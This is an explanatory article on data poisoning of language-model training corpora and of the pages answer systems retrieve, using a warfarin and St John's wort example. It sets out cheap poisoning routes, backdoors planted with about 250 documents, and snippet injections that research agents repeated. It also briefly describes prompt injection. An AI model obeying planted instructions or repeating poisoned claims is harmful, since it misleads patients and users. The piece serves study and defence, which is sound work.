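# Data poisoning of web-scale corpora and the weighting of sources in language model answers

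## How web text reaches an answer, and what counts as poisoning

A language model is a computer program that has learnt from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes by making one prediction after another. Answer systems are products that use a language model to reply to questions in prose. The model has learnt from a training corpus that its developers collected mostly from web pages, and many answer systems also search the web when they receive a question. Anyone can post on much of the web, so an anonymous forum comment or a concealed advertisement can end up in an answer that the reader takes for settled knowledge.

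In data poisoning, an attacker places or alters text so that a model that trains on it or retrieves it behaves as the attacker wants. The natural defence is to give weak sources less weight. How far a system can do this depends on what provenance information it has kept for each text, meaning the site it came from, who wrote it, when, and how it reached the system.

Someone might ask, "Can I take St John's wort with warfarin?" People take warfarin, which slows blood clotting, to prevent strokes and dangerous clots. St John's wort is a herbal remedy for depression. In *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, a page for patients, Britain's NHS says people on warfarin should not take the herb. Medsafe (2016), New Zealand's medicines regulator, lists warfarin among the drugs that the herb affects. A systematic review, *St John's wort (Hypericum perforatum)* (2002), had already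 classed the interaction as clinically significant, based on published studies and on case reports from health professionals and regulators.

According to the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), St John's wort strongly induces the cytochrome P-450 enzymes, which break down many medicines, so the body clears those medicines faster. Less warfarin in the blood means less protection against clots. A patient on warfarin who then stops taking the herb risks bleeding. The UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned, in a letter that the HIV information service i-Base reprints, that levels of the other medicine may rise until they are toxic when a patient stops the herb.

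Suppose somebody has asked this question on a forum, and an anonymous commenter has replied, "Took both for six months and was fine." He may be telling the truth, but a person does not feel the level of a drug falling, and according to the committee's letter, the strength of the herb varies between preparations. His experience is therefore very weak evidence for the next patient, even though his reply is short and confident and answers exactly what the patient asked.

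### The training route

Most companies that build language models publish little about how they assemble their training corpora. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly everything, and its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one real recipe in enough detail to follow the comment through each stage.

The developers began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. These contained 252.6 billion documents. At this point the forum page still has its address and a date attached, but the date is when the crawler fetched the page, which may be years after the comment was posted. The commenter's pseudonym and the time of his post aren't stored in separate fields. They appear only in the page's text, and are lost unless the program that strips out menus and layout leaves them in.

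The developers next filtered the pages, using rules that don't check whether a page is accurate. This is almost the only step that uses a page's address. They removed pages whose addresses contained banned words, mostly to get rid of spam and adult content, which took out about 1% of the pool. The other filters work on the text. Length rules alone removed 40%, and further rules dealt with odd symbols, repetition and languages other than English. About 38.7 billion documents were left.

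The developers then removed duplicates, which can obscure where a text came from. Other sites often copy forum threads. Where several documents had identical text, the developers kept one arbitrarily, so the remaining address may be that of a site that copied the text. Where documents were nearly identical, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, which, if anything, favors copies over the original. This left 9.7 billion documents in the corpus.

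A small classifier next gave each document a quality score. The developers had trained it to distinguish examples of good text, including explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), from ordinary web text. Within each of 24 topics, including health, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the best material up to seven times. This amounts to a source weight, a rule for how much a source counts, except that the classifier computes it from the wording. A thread that reads like a patient, friendly explanation can therefore score well even if its advice is dangerous. In the final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% come from Common Crawl pages and 0.04% from the separate Wikipedia and Wikibooks collection.

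What remains is the training itself. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the x's are the tokens of the document. Address, author and date appear nowhere in this expression unless they happen to be part of the text. Every document shifts the same set of parameters a little, and no entry in the finished model records which page caused which shift. If the commenter later deletes his post, the shift stays.

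Forum text can also enter late in training, rewritten as exam questions. In one such stage, Olmo 3 trains on 100 billion tokens of selected material, 5.9% of which came from Reddit. The developers chose forums that they considered academically relevant and had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite posts and their replies as multiple-choice questions with answers. They did this because, in a trial, the rewritten material raised scores on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, by three points. *FlexOlmo* (2025), a report on a related model, describes a similar procedure, in which the researchers found the forums by searching Reddit with queries adapted from the MMLU questions, some of which are medical. If a comment like the one on warfarin went through this process, it would no longer even be in the first person. One man's testimony that he "took both and was fine" could become a quiz item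 whose correct option is "Yes, the two are safe together", which has the form of textbook knowledge.

*Dolma* (2024), an older corpus from the same institute, drew on 378 million posts from a Reddit archive. The researchers tested three formats: separate posts, the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, and whole threads. They chose separate posts because small test models trained on them did best on benchmarks. This format separates the comment on warfarin from its question, so the model doesn't see what "both" refers to. The researchers used votes only to filter comments, dropping those with fewer than three. They also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, which would have excluded the one-liner about six months, while a long, rambling version of the same story with three votes could have passed.

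Losing the address is a choice on the developers' part. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, point out that standard training treats a joke about Apple's chief executive Tim Cook ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and his biography as equivalent samples. Their alternative puts the web domain in front of each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without it. In the notation above, the model now predicts with

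p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where c is the domain, for instance en.wikipedia.org. A model with 1.6 billion parameters reached the same average test score with a third less data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a larger saving for the full address, with 60 billion tokens doing the work of 100 billion, and none for labels of quality or topic. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), quality scores help too if they are fine-grained enough.

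These gains in training speed and general test scores do not show that a model will side with a regulator when a forum comment disagrees. Gao and colleagues also concluded from experiments with scrambled addresses that the address mainly serves to group documents from the same source. A domain is a coarse label, because everyone who posts on Reddit shares the same one, including both pharmacists and people posting pranks.

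### The retrieval route

Many answer systems supplement the model's parameters with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents relevant to the question and the model uses them to write its answer. Some researchers use the term only for systems that search a fixed collection. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, also apply it to products that search the live web, such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search, and this wider sense is the useful one here. They describe a sequence of four operations, which they have to infer from outside because the companies reveal little about how they choose sources.

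The system first rewrites the question as one or more searches. "Can I take St John's wort with warfarin?" might become "St John's wort warfarin interaction", which matches the wording of official pages, or "taking St John's wort with warfarin experiences", which matches the wording of the forum. The choice of search can determine whether the commenter's page comes up, and he has no control over it.

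A search engine then returns candidate pages. Each result comes with its address, and often a date, so its provenance is clearer than anywhere on the training route. Another program then reranks the candidates before the model receives them. According to Liu and colleagues, it scores them for relevance and credibility, so reranking is an obvious place to give the NHS more weight than an anonymous account. Outsiders can only estimate how much a given product does this.

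Some systems then give the model the whole page, while others give it only the snippet, the line or two that a search engine shows under each result (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*). On the whole page, the warfarin comment is one reply among others, and the next may well tell the commenter that he was lucky, but a snippet may show his comment alone. The model gets his name and the time of posting only if the search engine or page-reading program included them in the text it extracted.

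Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. In a simulation that left the live web unchanged, Zhang and colleagues added one sentence recommending Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant they had invented, to the snippet of a Reddit page about food in Austin, Texas. A research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a report from the results, then told its user that Sol Azteca was "highly recommended", with a numbered reference to the Reddit page. The reference kept the page's address, but that address identified only the thread, which has many authors. A reader who follows it finds a long page of mostly honest advice, some of it years old, and has to work out who recommended the restaurant and when.

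The main practical difference between retrieval and training is that a system that retrieves a page has its address when answering and could use it, while a model trained on the page with the standard recipe does not have the address. Many products combine the two routes, so the same text can reach an answer twice, once with an address and once without.

### Poisoning and its neighbours

Defining data poisoning as placing or altering text to change what a model does is too broad. A hospital that rewrites its page on warfarin in short, quotable sentences, hoping that answer systems will pick them up, fits this definition. Its rewriting is generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and placing web content so that answer systems cite or repeat it, and nobody would call it poisoning. The definition therefore needs a further condition, which the hospital's rewriting does not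 meet, that the people who run or use the system would reject the model's behaviour if they knew how it had come about.

Some generative engine optimization (GEO) counts as poisoning, depending more on whether the content is honest than on the technique. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to publish posts about a research topic they had made up, and an answer system cited one of the posts within an hour. If the buyer had been a fraudster, the same service would have been poisoning.

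Researchers disagree about what counts as poisoning. Liu and colleagues reserve "corpus poisoning" for attackers who can write directly into the collection that a system searches, and treat ordinary posting on public sites as something separate. Zhang and colleagues use the term even when an attacker only adds a comment to a public thread. Their broader definition is more useful here, because a patient who reads the answer is no safer if the attacker needed only a free account. They also say that the attacker wants to get one product or claim into the generated report and is content for the rest to be good, which helps explain why poisoning is hard to notice.

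Prompt injection is a different technique, in which the attacker hides instructions in a document, for example a line in white letters telling the model to ignore its other sources and call the herb safe. It works if the model follows the instructions. Poisoned text in the narrower sense contains a claim rather than a command, such as "Took both for six months and was fine," and works if the model uses the claim as evidence. A filter that searches documents for hidden instructions will not flag such a claim.

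Sincere errors, jokes and ordinary advertisements fall outside the definition because their writers have human readers in mind. Any effect on a model is accidental, though the model can still produce a very bad answer as a result.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google was rolling out AI Overviews, the written answers that appear with its search results, to everyone in the United States. One answer suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Fortune (2024) and others found the apparent source, a Reddit user's joke from eleven years earlier. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* named the user in its headline and connected the answer with Google's yearly payment to Reddit for data.

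The Reddit deal is a doubtful explanation for the glue answer. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post published soon afterwards, Google said that the feature does not simply write from training data and is built to show only what top search results support. That is the retrieval route, and Google's search engine had indexed Reddit for years before the deal. The company attributed the glue answer to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". It also reported finding breaches of its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview, but that figure is little guide to how often an answer is merely wrong.

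As the Daily Dot observed, the old comment could not have been a deliberate attempt to fool the feature. Readers of the original thread had enough context, including the surrounding comments, to recognise the joke, but the answer repeated the recipe without any of that context.

Google's post describes a second case in which misleading provenance led to a bad answer. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, AI Overviews answered from a satirical article. Almost nobody had ever asked the question seriously, so there was little else to find, which Google calls a "data void". A company that makes geological software had republished the satire on its website, and the answer linked to that copy, so the satire appeared to come from a source with expertise on rocks.

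Some weeks later, 9to5Google reported that AI Overviews was again recommending glue in response to a search on how much to add to pizza. This time it drew on news articles about the original mistake. This error is even harder to blame on a bad source, because the journalists wrote accurately and in good faith. The system mistook the bad advice they quoted for a recommendation, which no amount of distrust towards Reddit would have prevented.

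Pranksters sometimes set out to manipulate search engines and AI. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) recalls that in 2005 pranksters made a search for "miserable failure" lead to George W. Bush's official biography. In February 2024, after news of Google's deal with Reddit, Reddit users discussed how to feed AI fake posts, according to the Daily Dot. Unlike the man who joked about glue, these users were also planning to poison data.

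### Four writers, one comment

The same comment about warfarin, "Took both for six months and was fine," could now come from any of four authors.

Suppose first that an honest patient wrote it, and every word is true. This is not poisoning, even if a reader or a model wrongly infers "it is safe" from "he was fine". The patient may not have intended that inference.

A joke counts as data poisoning if the writer posted it to see whether an answer system would repeat it, as Reddit users did in February 2024, even if he did it only for amusement. If he meant to fool other forum members, who know his habits, it is a joke in poor taste but not poisoning.

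The supplement seller's comment is dishonest because he has never taken warfarin and is trying to sell capsules. If he only wants to reach people who read the forum, the comment is a familiar kind of covert advertising, but it becomes poisoning when he posts there because he has noticed that answer systems cite that forum. Zhang and colleagues report that a Reddit community devoted to medical supplements recognised that it was under this sort of attack and changed its moderation.

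The saboteur wants answer systems to give dangerous advice, so he is clearly a poisoner. Malice alone would not make him one. If he wanted to hurt the forum's human readers and never thought of AI, his act would not be data poisoning, though it would be at least as wicked.

The cases differ in what the writer was trying to do, and to whom. That is the right basis for blaming people, and probably for banning them, but an answer system cannot use it because it receives the same eight words each time, with whatever information about their origin survives. Investigators can sometimes infer a purpose from circumstances, as when thirty new accounts post the same sentence in one afternoon. But that is again evidence about the source, and a careful seller or saboteur will post once from an old account and look exactly like the patient.

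Knowing why each comment was written would not help the person asking, either. The herb lowers the level of warfarin in her blood whoever wrote the comment, and a system that discounted only malicious posts would still give the honest patient's post full weight. After the glue incident, Google made several changes, one of which was to limit the use of user-generated content, text that ordinary account holders can post or edit, in answers where it could mislead. That rule depends on the kind of source and the kind of question, so Google can apply it without knowing the writer's motives. Since a system can't determine intent, it has only the text and its source to judge by. On a drug interaction, an unsupported report from one anonymous account deserves the same small weight whichever of the four writers posted it.

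## Poisoning through training data

According to the dilution argument, the size of a corpus protects it from poisoning. An anonymous comment about warfarin adds only a few words to a corpus of trillions, so it can't change what a model learns, and anyone who wanted to do that would have to write a sizeable part of the web. Whether this is right matters a great deal because, under the standard recipe, a model usually trains on a page without its address or author, which might have justified giving the page less weight.

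The argument assumes that a poisoner will find it hard to get text into the corpus, and that the text's effect depends on its share of the corpus, so that the same hundred pages do less harm in a larger one. It also assumes that any effect will fade in post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and that the developers' tests will reveal any effect that survives.

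For a model's general quality, dilution does work. If a fraction ε of the corpus is poison, training minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that if these losses are smooth, a little poison moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε, while the error on clean text grows only with ε². That error is at its minimum when there is no poison, and near a minimum a small step makes little difference. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. In the researchers' own training runs the damage followed some other power of ε, which was not a whole number and drifted with the size of the model and the length of training. It still shrank as the share of poison shrank.

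However, Halder and colleagues measured how well their models predicted ordinary text, and a model can learn something dangerous without getting worse at this.

### Getting text into the corpus

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two cheap ways an attacker could do this.

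Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright problems. People who train on the pictures download them from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired and are for sale. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys such a domain and replaces the picture at the old address, so people who train on the dataset get a different picture from the one the maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large sets of captioned images. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 pictures.

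The researchers bought a few of these domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none. To test whether such small amounts could matter, they trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

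Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than on the live site. In a frontrunning attack, someone adds false text to an article just before the snapshot program copies it. Volunteers usually remove the text from the site quickly, but it stays in the snapshot. The program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a particular article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits alone that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They add that blocks on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

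Even the full 6.5% would be a small share of a modern corpus. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's final mix, so the poisoned articles would be less than 0.003% of it. That is still about 150 million tokens, and it is not obvious whether developers should judge the risk by the share or by the number of tokens.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against each attack. For image lists, the maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short string computed from the file that almost certainly changes if the file is altered. The downloading program computes the hash again and discards any picture that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted this. However, the check also rejects pictures that have been changed harmlessly, for example by resizing. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1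 million matched the originals.

A hash proves that a file is the same one the maintainer saw, but not that its contents are reliable. Hashing the forum thread about St John's wort would ensure that later readers receive the comment "Took both for six months and was fine" exactly as the commenter typed it, whether or not the combination is safe.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested visiting articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when each one will be copied. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a snapshot program that spread its visits over 24 hours would capture only about one false edit in ten. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

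Neither defence does much to protect Common Crawl, the source of most of Olmo 3's text. Nobody vetted its pages, so there is no approved version to compare them with, and it has no editors to correct them.

Nor does an attacker need expired domains or careful timing to reach it, because many pages have a comment box. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, traced what would happen to planted comments on their way into Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. They worked on stored copies of web pages and left the real sites alone. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% carried comments. When the researchers replaced those comments with their own, 71.9% of the new ones survived the program that extracts text from a page, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for rule-breaking, language and quality. Multiplying these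 gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia contributes. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because one attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allowed it. A more worrying result is that the filters hardly distinguished the planted comments from the originals, which passed at a rate of 7.2%.

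Rewriting the text doesn't reliably remove planted material either. Graf and colleagues also tested the kind of rewriting that turned Reddit posts into quiz questions for Olmo 3. It destroyed strings of gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the biased claims, as expected of a process meant to change the form and keep the content. The researchers suggest that extraction programs should mark comments separately from the main text of a page. Developers could then drop the comments, give them less weight, or train with labels that show the source.

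### A fixed number of documents

A determined person can evidently get something into a corpus. According to the dilution argument, it will be too little to affect the model. Researchers have tested this claim mostly with backdoors, which are behaviours that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a certain trigger, such as an odd string of characters, appears in the input.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens. The same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be 5.9 billion, which is a lot for one person to insert unnoticed. If an attack's success depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned, developers become safer as they enlarge the corpus.

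In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a long run of random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

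The measure of success was perplexity, which indicates how improbable a piece of text is and rises sharply when a model starts producing nonsense. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. In a corpus of N tokens their share is 420,000/N, which falls steadily as the corpus grows:

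| Corpus | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| For the 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| For the 2-billion-parameter model | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| For the 7-billion-parameter model | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| For the 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Olmo 3's final mix | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the experiment stopped at 260 billion tokens. If an attacker had to match the smallest model's 0.0035% in Olmo 3's mix, he would need about 123,000 documents, compared with 250 if only the number of poisoned documents matters.

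The large amount of clean text probably doesn't help because it doesn't contain the trigger. A page on gardening, for example, does very little to correct the model's prediction of what follows the trigger. The model learns that almost entirely from documents that contain the trigger, and the attacker wrote all of them. Adding another trillion tokens of text about gardening doesn't change this.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. When they varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small set of examples) and increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

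Later papers have applied the figure of 250 too broadly. Graf and colleagues use it to estimate that an attacker would have to try commenting on between 100,000 and a million pages. But their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, on pages full of other text, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents were long and consisted largely of poison. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review, goes further. It treats the absolute count as what decides success across medical AI in general and rejects percentages as a measure of the threat.

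More recent experiments suggest that training a model to perform a complicated behaviour takes much more poison than a simple one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) concerns models that carry out tasks rather than just write text. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts by the end of training. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, although 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. These are single training runs, so the exact percentages might differ in a repeat.

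Post-training removes some backdoors and not others. Zhang, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned their models on sample conversations and then applied preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. The gibberish backdoor and one that made the model repeat confidential instructions survived both stages. The gibberish backdoor did so even when the poison was only 0.001% of tokens. A backdoor intended to make the model comply with harmful requests did not survive, though the trigger still disrupted the model's replies. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, but they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

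In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, post-training made the backdoor more effective. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the trigger worked on 0.2% of prompts after pretraining and on 22.5% after the first round of fine-tuning, perhaps because the pretrained model could not yet carry out the tasks at all. A developer who tested the model before fine-tuning would have found almost nothing wrong.

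### Changing what a model says about a drug

A patient who asks about St John's wort and warfarin doesn't type a trigger, so the poison can mislead her only by changing the model's answer to a plain question. The NHS page and many others contradict the poison on that question, so dilution with clean text has a better chance of working here than against a backdoor. But only pages about the herb and the drug dilute the poison, and there are far fewer of them than there are pages on the web.

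Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried this too, with 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. In the factual ones they always promoted the wrong answer, such as that California is larger than Texas. They wrote the poison as conversations in which an assistant gives the favoured answer. They then measured which of two opposite replies the model assigned a higher probability, using questions that were not in the training data. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus shifted the models towards the favoured answers, and the shift survived post-training. They tested a much smaller share, 0.001%, only with gibberish, so that result is little evidence about beliefs.

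Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean conversations largely removed the effect of poisoning. They trained models of five sizes on data that promoted one name over another in three pairs, including the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison at 0.1% of tokens raised the rate at which the model preferred the promoted name from 52.5% to 71.5%, and poison at 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. After fine-tuning, the gap between the models given the larger dose and unpoisoned ones shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The gap vanished when the researchers wrote the poison as plain prose without question and answer labels, the format closest to a forum comment.

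The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift after fine-tuning, so on this evidence lasting poisoning is harder in larger models. But the trend comes from five small models and one fine-tuning recipe, which is too little to rely on. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used different fine-tuning data, which may be why their shifts lasted. Developers also increasingly update models with more web text after fine-tuning, and *Layer of Truth* (2025) investigates whether a falsehood repeated in that text can overwrite a fact the model had already learnt.

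A model's brand preferences are also easier to change than its answers about medical facts. Most people who write about Citroën and Renault are expressing personal taste, and the unpoisoned models showed little preference between the two. Official advice on St John's wort and warfarin is consistent.

### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

The most direct evidence on medicine comes from an experiment by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US government's patient-safety network, AHRQ PSNet, summarises the experiment's conclusion that even a small amount of medical misinformation in the training data can produce a harmful model.

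The team worked with the Pile, a public training corpus. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in the Pile mentioned at least one of these topics. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical falsehoods, then made modified copies of the corpus in which these replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. Models trained on these copies gave more false answers on the targeted topics, and also more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

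They then reduced the dose until misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful completions still rose by 4.8%. TechSpot instead reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose, which is hard to interpret by itself because unpoisoned models also make mistakes. Neither account explains how the team decided that an answer was harmful. A missing warning and a recommendation to operate without anaesthetic might both count, and a reader would want to know how many there were of each.

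The team also estimated that poisoning Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, would take 40,000 false articles, which a language model could write for under $100. The estimate assumes that the effect depends on the share of training text that is poisoned. At 0.001%, that is 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. If poisoning with medical claims worked like the gibberish backdoor, far fewer articles would be enough. If it worked like the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' study, even 40,000 might have little effect after fine-tuning. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good replies, did not repair the poisoned medical models, which is evidence against that second possibility. But nobody in these studies poisoned a model of Llama 2's size, so the 40,000 figure is a projection.

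A small, fixed number of poisoned documents can plant a simple triggered behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. For medical claims, there is evidence that a small share of poisoned documents does harm, but no evidence that a fixed number is enough regardless of the corpus's size. A single comment about herbal capsules is far below both the number in the first case and the share in the second.

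### Why the tests missed it

On five standard medical benchmarks, the poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones, probably because few of the questions cover the poisoned topics. If an exam of 1,000 questions includes one on St John's wort and warfarin, a model that has learnt the wrong answer loses a tenth of a percentage point. At a score of around 80%, chance variation in which questions are included can move the result by more than a full point, which would hide the loss. Many benchmarks are also multiple choice, which is quite different from writing advice to a patient who has left out relevant facts.

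Benchmarks also fail to detect other kinds of tampering. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* reports that models fine-tuned on poisoned examples recommended dangerous drug combinations more often and vaccines less often, with no loss on medical benchmarks. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attacker who can edit the model itself. Changing 1.1% of its parameters was enough to insert false biomedical facts while its performance on other medical tasks held steady. This attack requires far more access than a forum account gives, but it confirms that an attacker can add one false fact to a model without disturbing thousands of true ones.

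Alber and colleagues' remedy was to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. Their screen picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks them up in the graph, and flags statements that the graph doesn't support. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, the screen caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation and can run on ordinary consumer hardware.

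It also raises false alarms. Artsi and colleagues give an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the proportion of bad content caught (recall, R) with the proportion of alarms that are justified (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

At a recall of 91.9%, precision works out to about 80%, so about one in five alarms was false. In everyday use, where most answers are sound, a larger share of alarms would probably be false.

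A screen of this kind has a great advantage over source weighting because it doesn't depend on where a claim came from. "St John's wort is safe with warfarin" conflicts with a well-established interaction whether the model learnt it from a saboteur or from an honest patient. The screen would be less likely to catch "Many people report taking both without problems." That sentence may be true, and it asserts no relationship between the herb and the drug for the graph to contradict, but a patient could easily take it as permission to combine them.

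## Poisoning through the pages a system retrieves

Someone who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to train a model on it, and fine-tuning may then undo the effect. Poisoning the pages a system retrieves avoids both problems. An answer system may fetch only a dozen pages for a question, and the model uses them immediately, so a planted sentence competes with the rest of those pages rather than with trillions of training tokens. The poisoner needs no access to the model or its training corpus, but the system must fetch the page that contains the planted sentence.

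He doesn't know how people will word their questions or how the system will turn them into searches. One patient might ask about St John's wort and warfarin, another about "herbal antidepressants on blood thinners". But in practice, many wordings lead to the same few pages, so he doesn't have to plant his comment on hundreds of them.

### The same pages for many questions

Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech researchers who invented the Sol Azteca restaurant, measured how often this happens. For a set of related questions Q, they define the recurrence of a page u as

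ρ(u) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / (number of questions in Q)

A page with a recurrence of 1 comes up however the user phrases the question.

The researchers chose subjects where other people's experience is useful and manipulation could be profitable, such as dating apps, antivirus software and cancelling a broadband contract. They had a language model reword each question several times, then ran 176 questions on 11 topics through STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three research agents with public code.

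Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from eight platforms for user-generated content, and Reddit supplied more than half of these. In at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. An attacker can find such pages just by typing likely questions into a search engine and noting which editable pages keep coming up.

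Weight-loss supplements were an exception. Each agent found at most one recurring user-generated page on that topic, probably because health authorities' websites dominate the results. A patient who asks about St John's wort and warfarin may get similar protection, since several official pages answer her question directly.

### Thirteen added words

As in the Sol Azteca example, the researchers altered only what the agents received. A program added a sentence to the text of a chosen page on its way to the agent, so the agent received the sentence only if the search engine returned that page.

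For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often and added about 13 words to its search snippet, which is typically about 25 words long. The added text promoted things that don't exist, such as a dating app called SilverPath, so any mention of them in the final report could only have come from that text.

The attack has to succeed twice. The agent must receive the altered snippet (exposure), and its report must then name the invented product (mention):

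Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure)

| Agent | Runs with exposure | Mentions among exposed runs | Mentions among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that cite the planted text, but according to the detailed results, it is the share of exposed runs in which the report named the product. Across all runs, the range is 22% to 37%, which is still high for one sentence on one page. When the researchers altered three pages per topic, the range rose to 33–46%, mainly because the agents were more likely to retrieve at least one of them.

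Plausibility also seems to matter. In exposed runs, STORM always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model is more cautious about unknown currencies. Each topic had at most 22 questions, so the percentages are rough. Wording may matter too. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Harold Triedman, one of the researchers, says that a short text very similar to the question can be "particularly convincing to an LLM". By that reasoning, "Yes, you can take St John's wort with warfarin" would be more effective poison than "Took both for six months and was fine."

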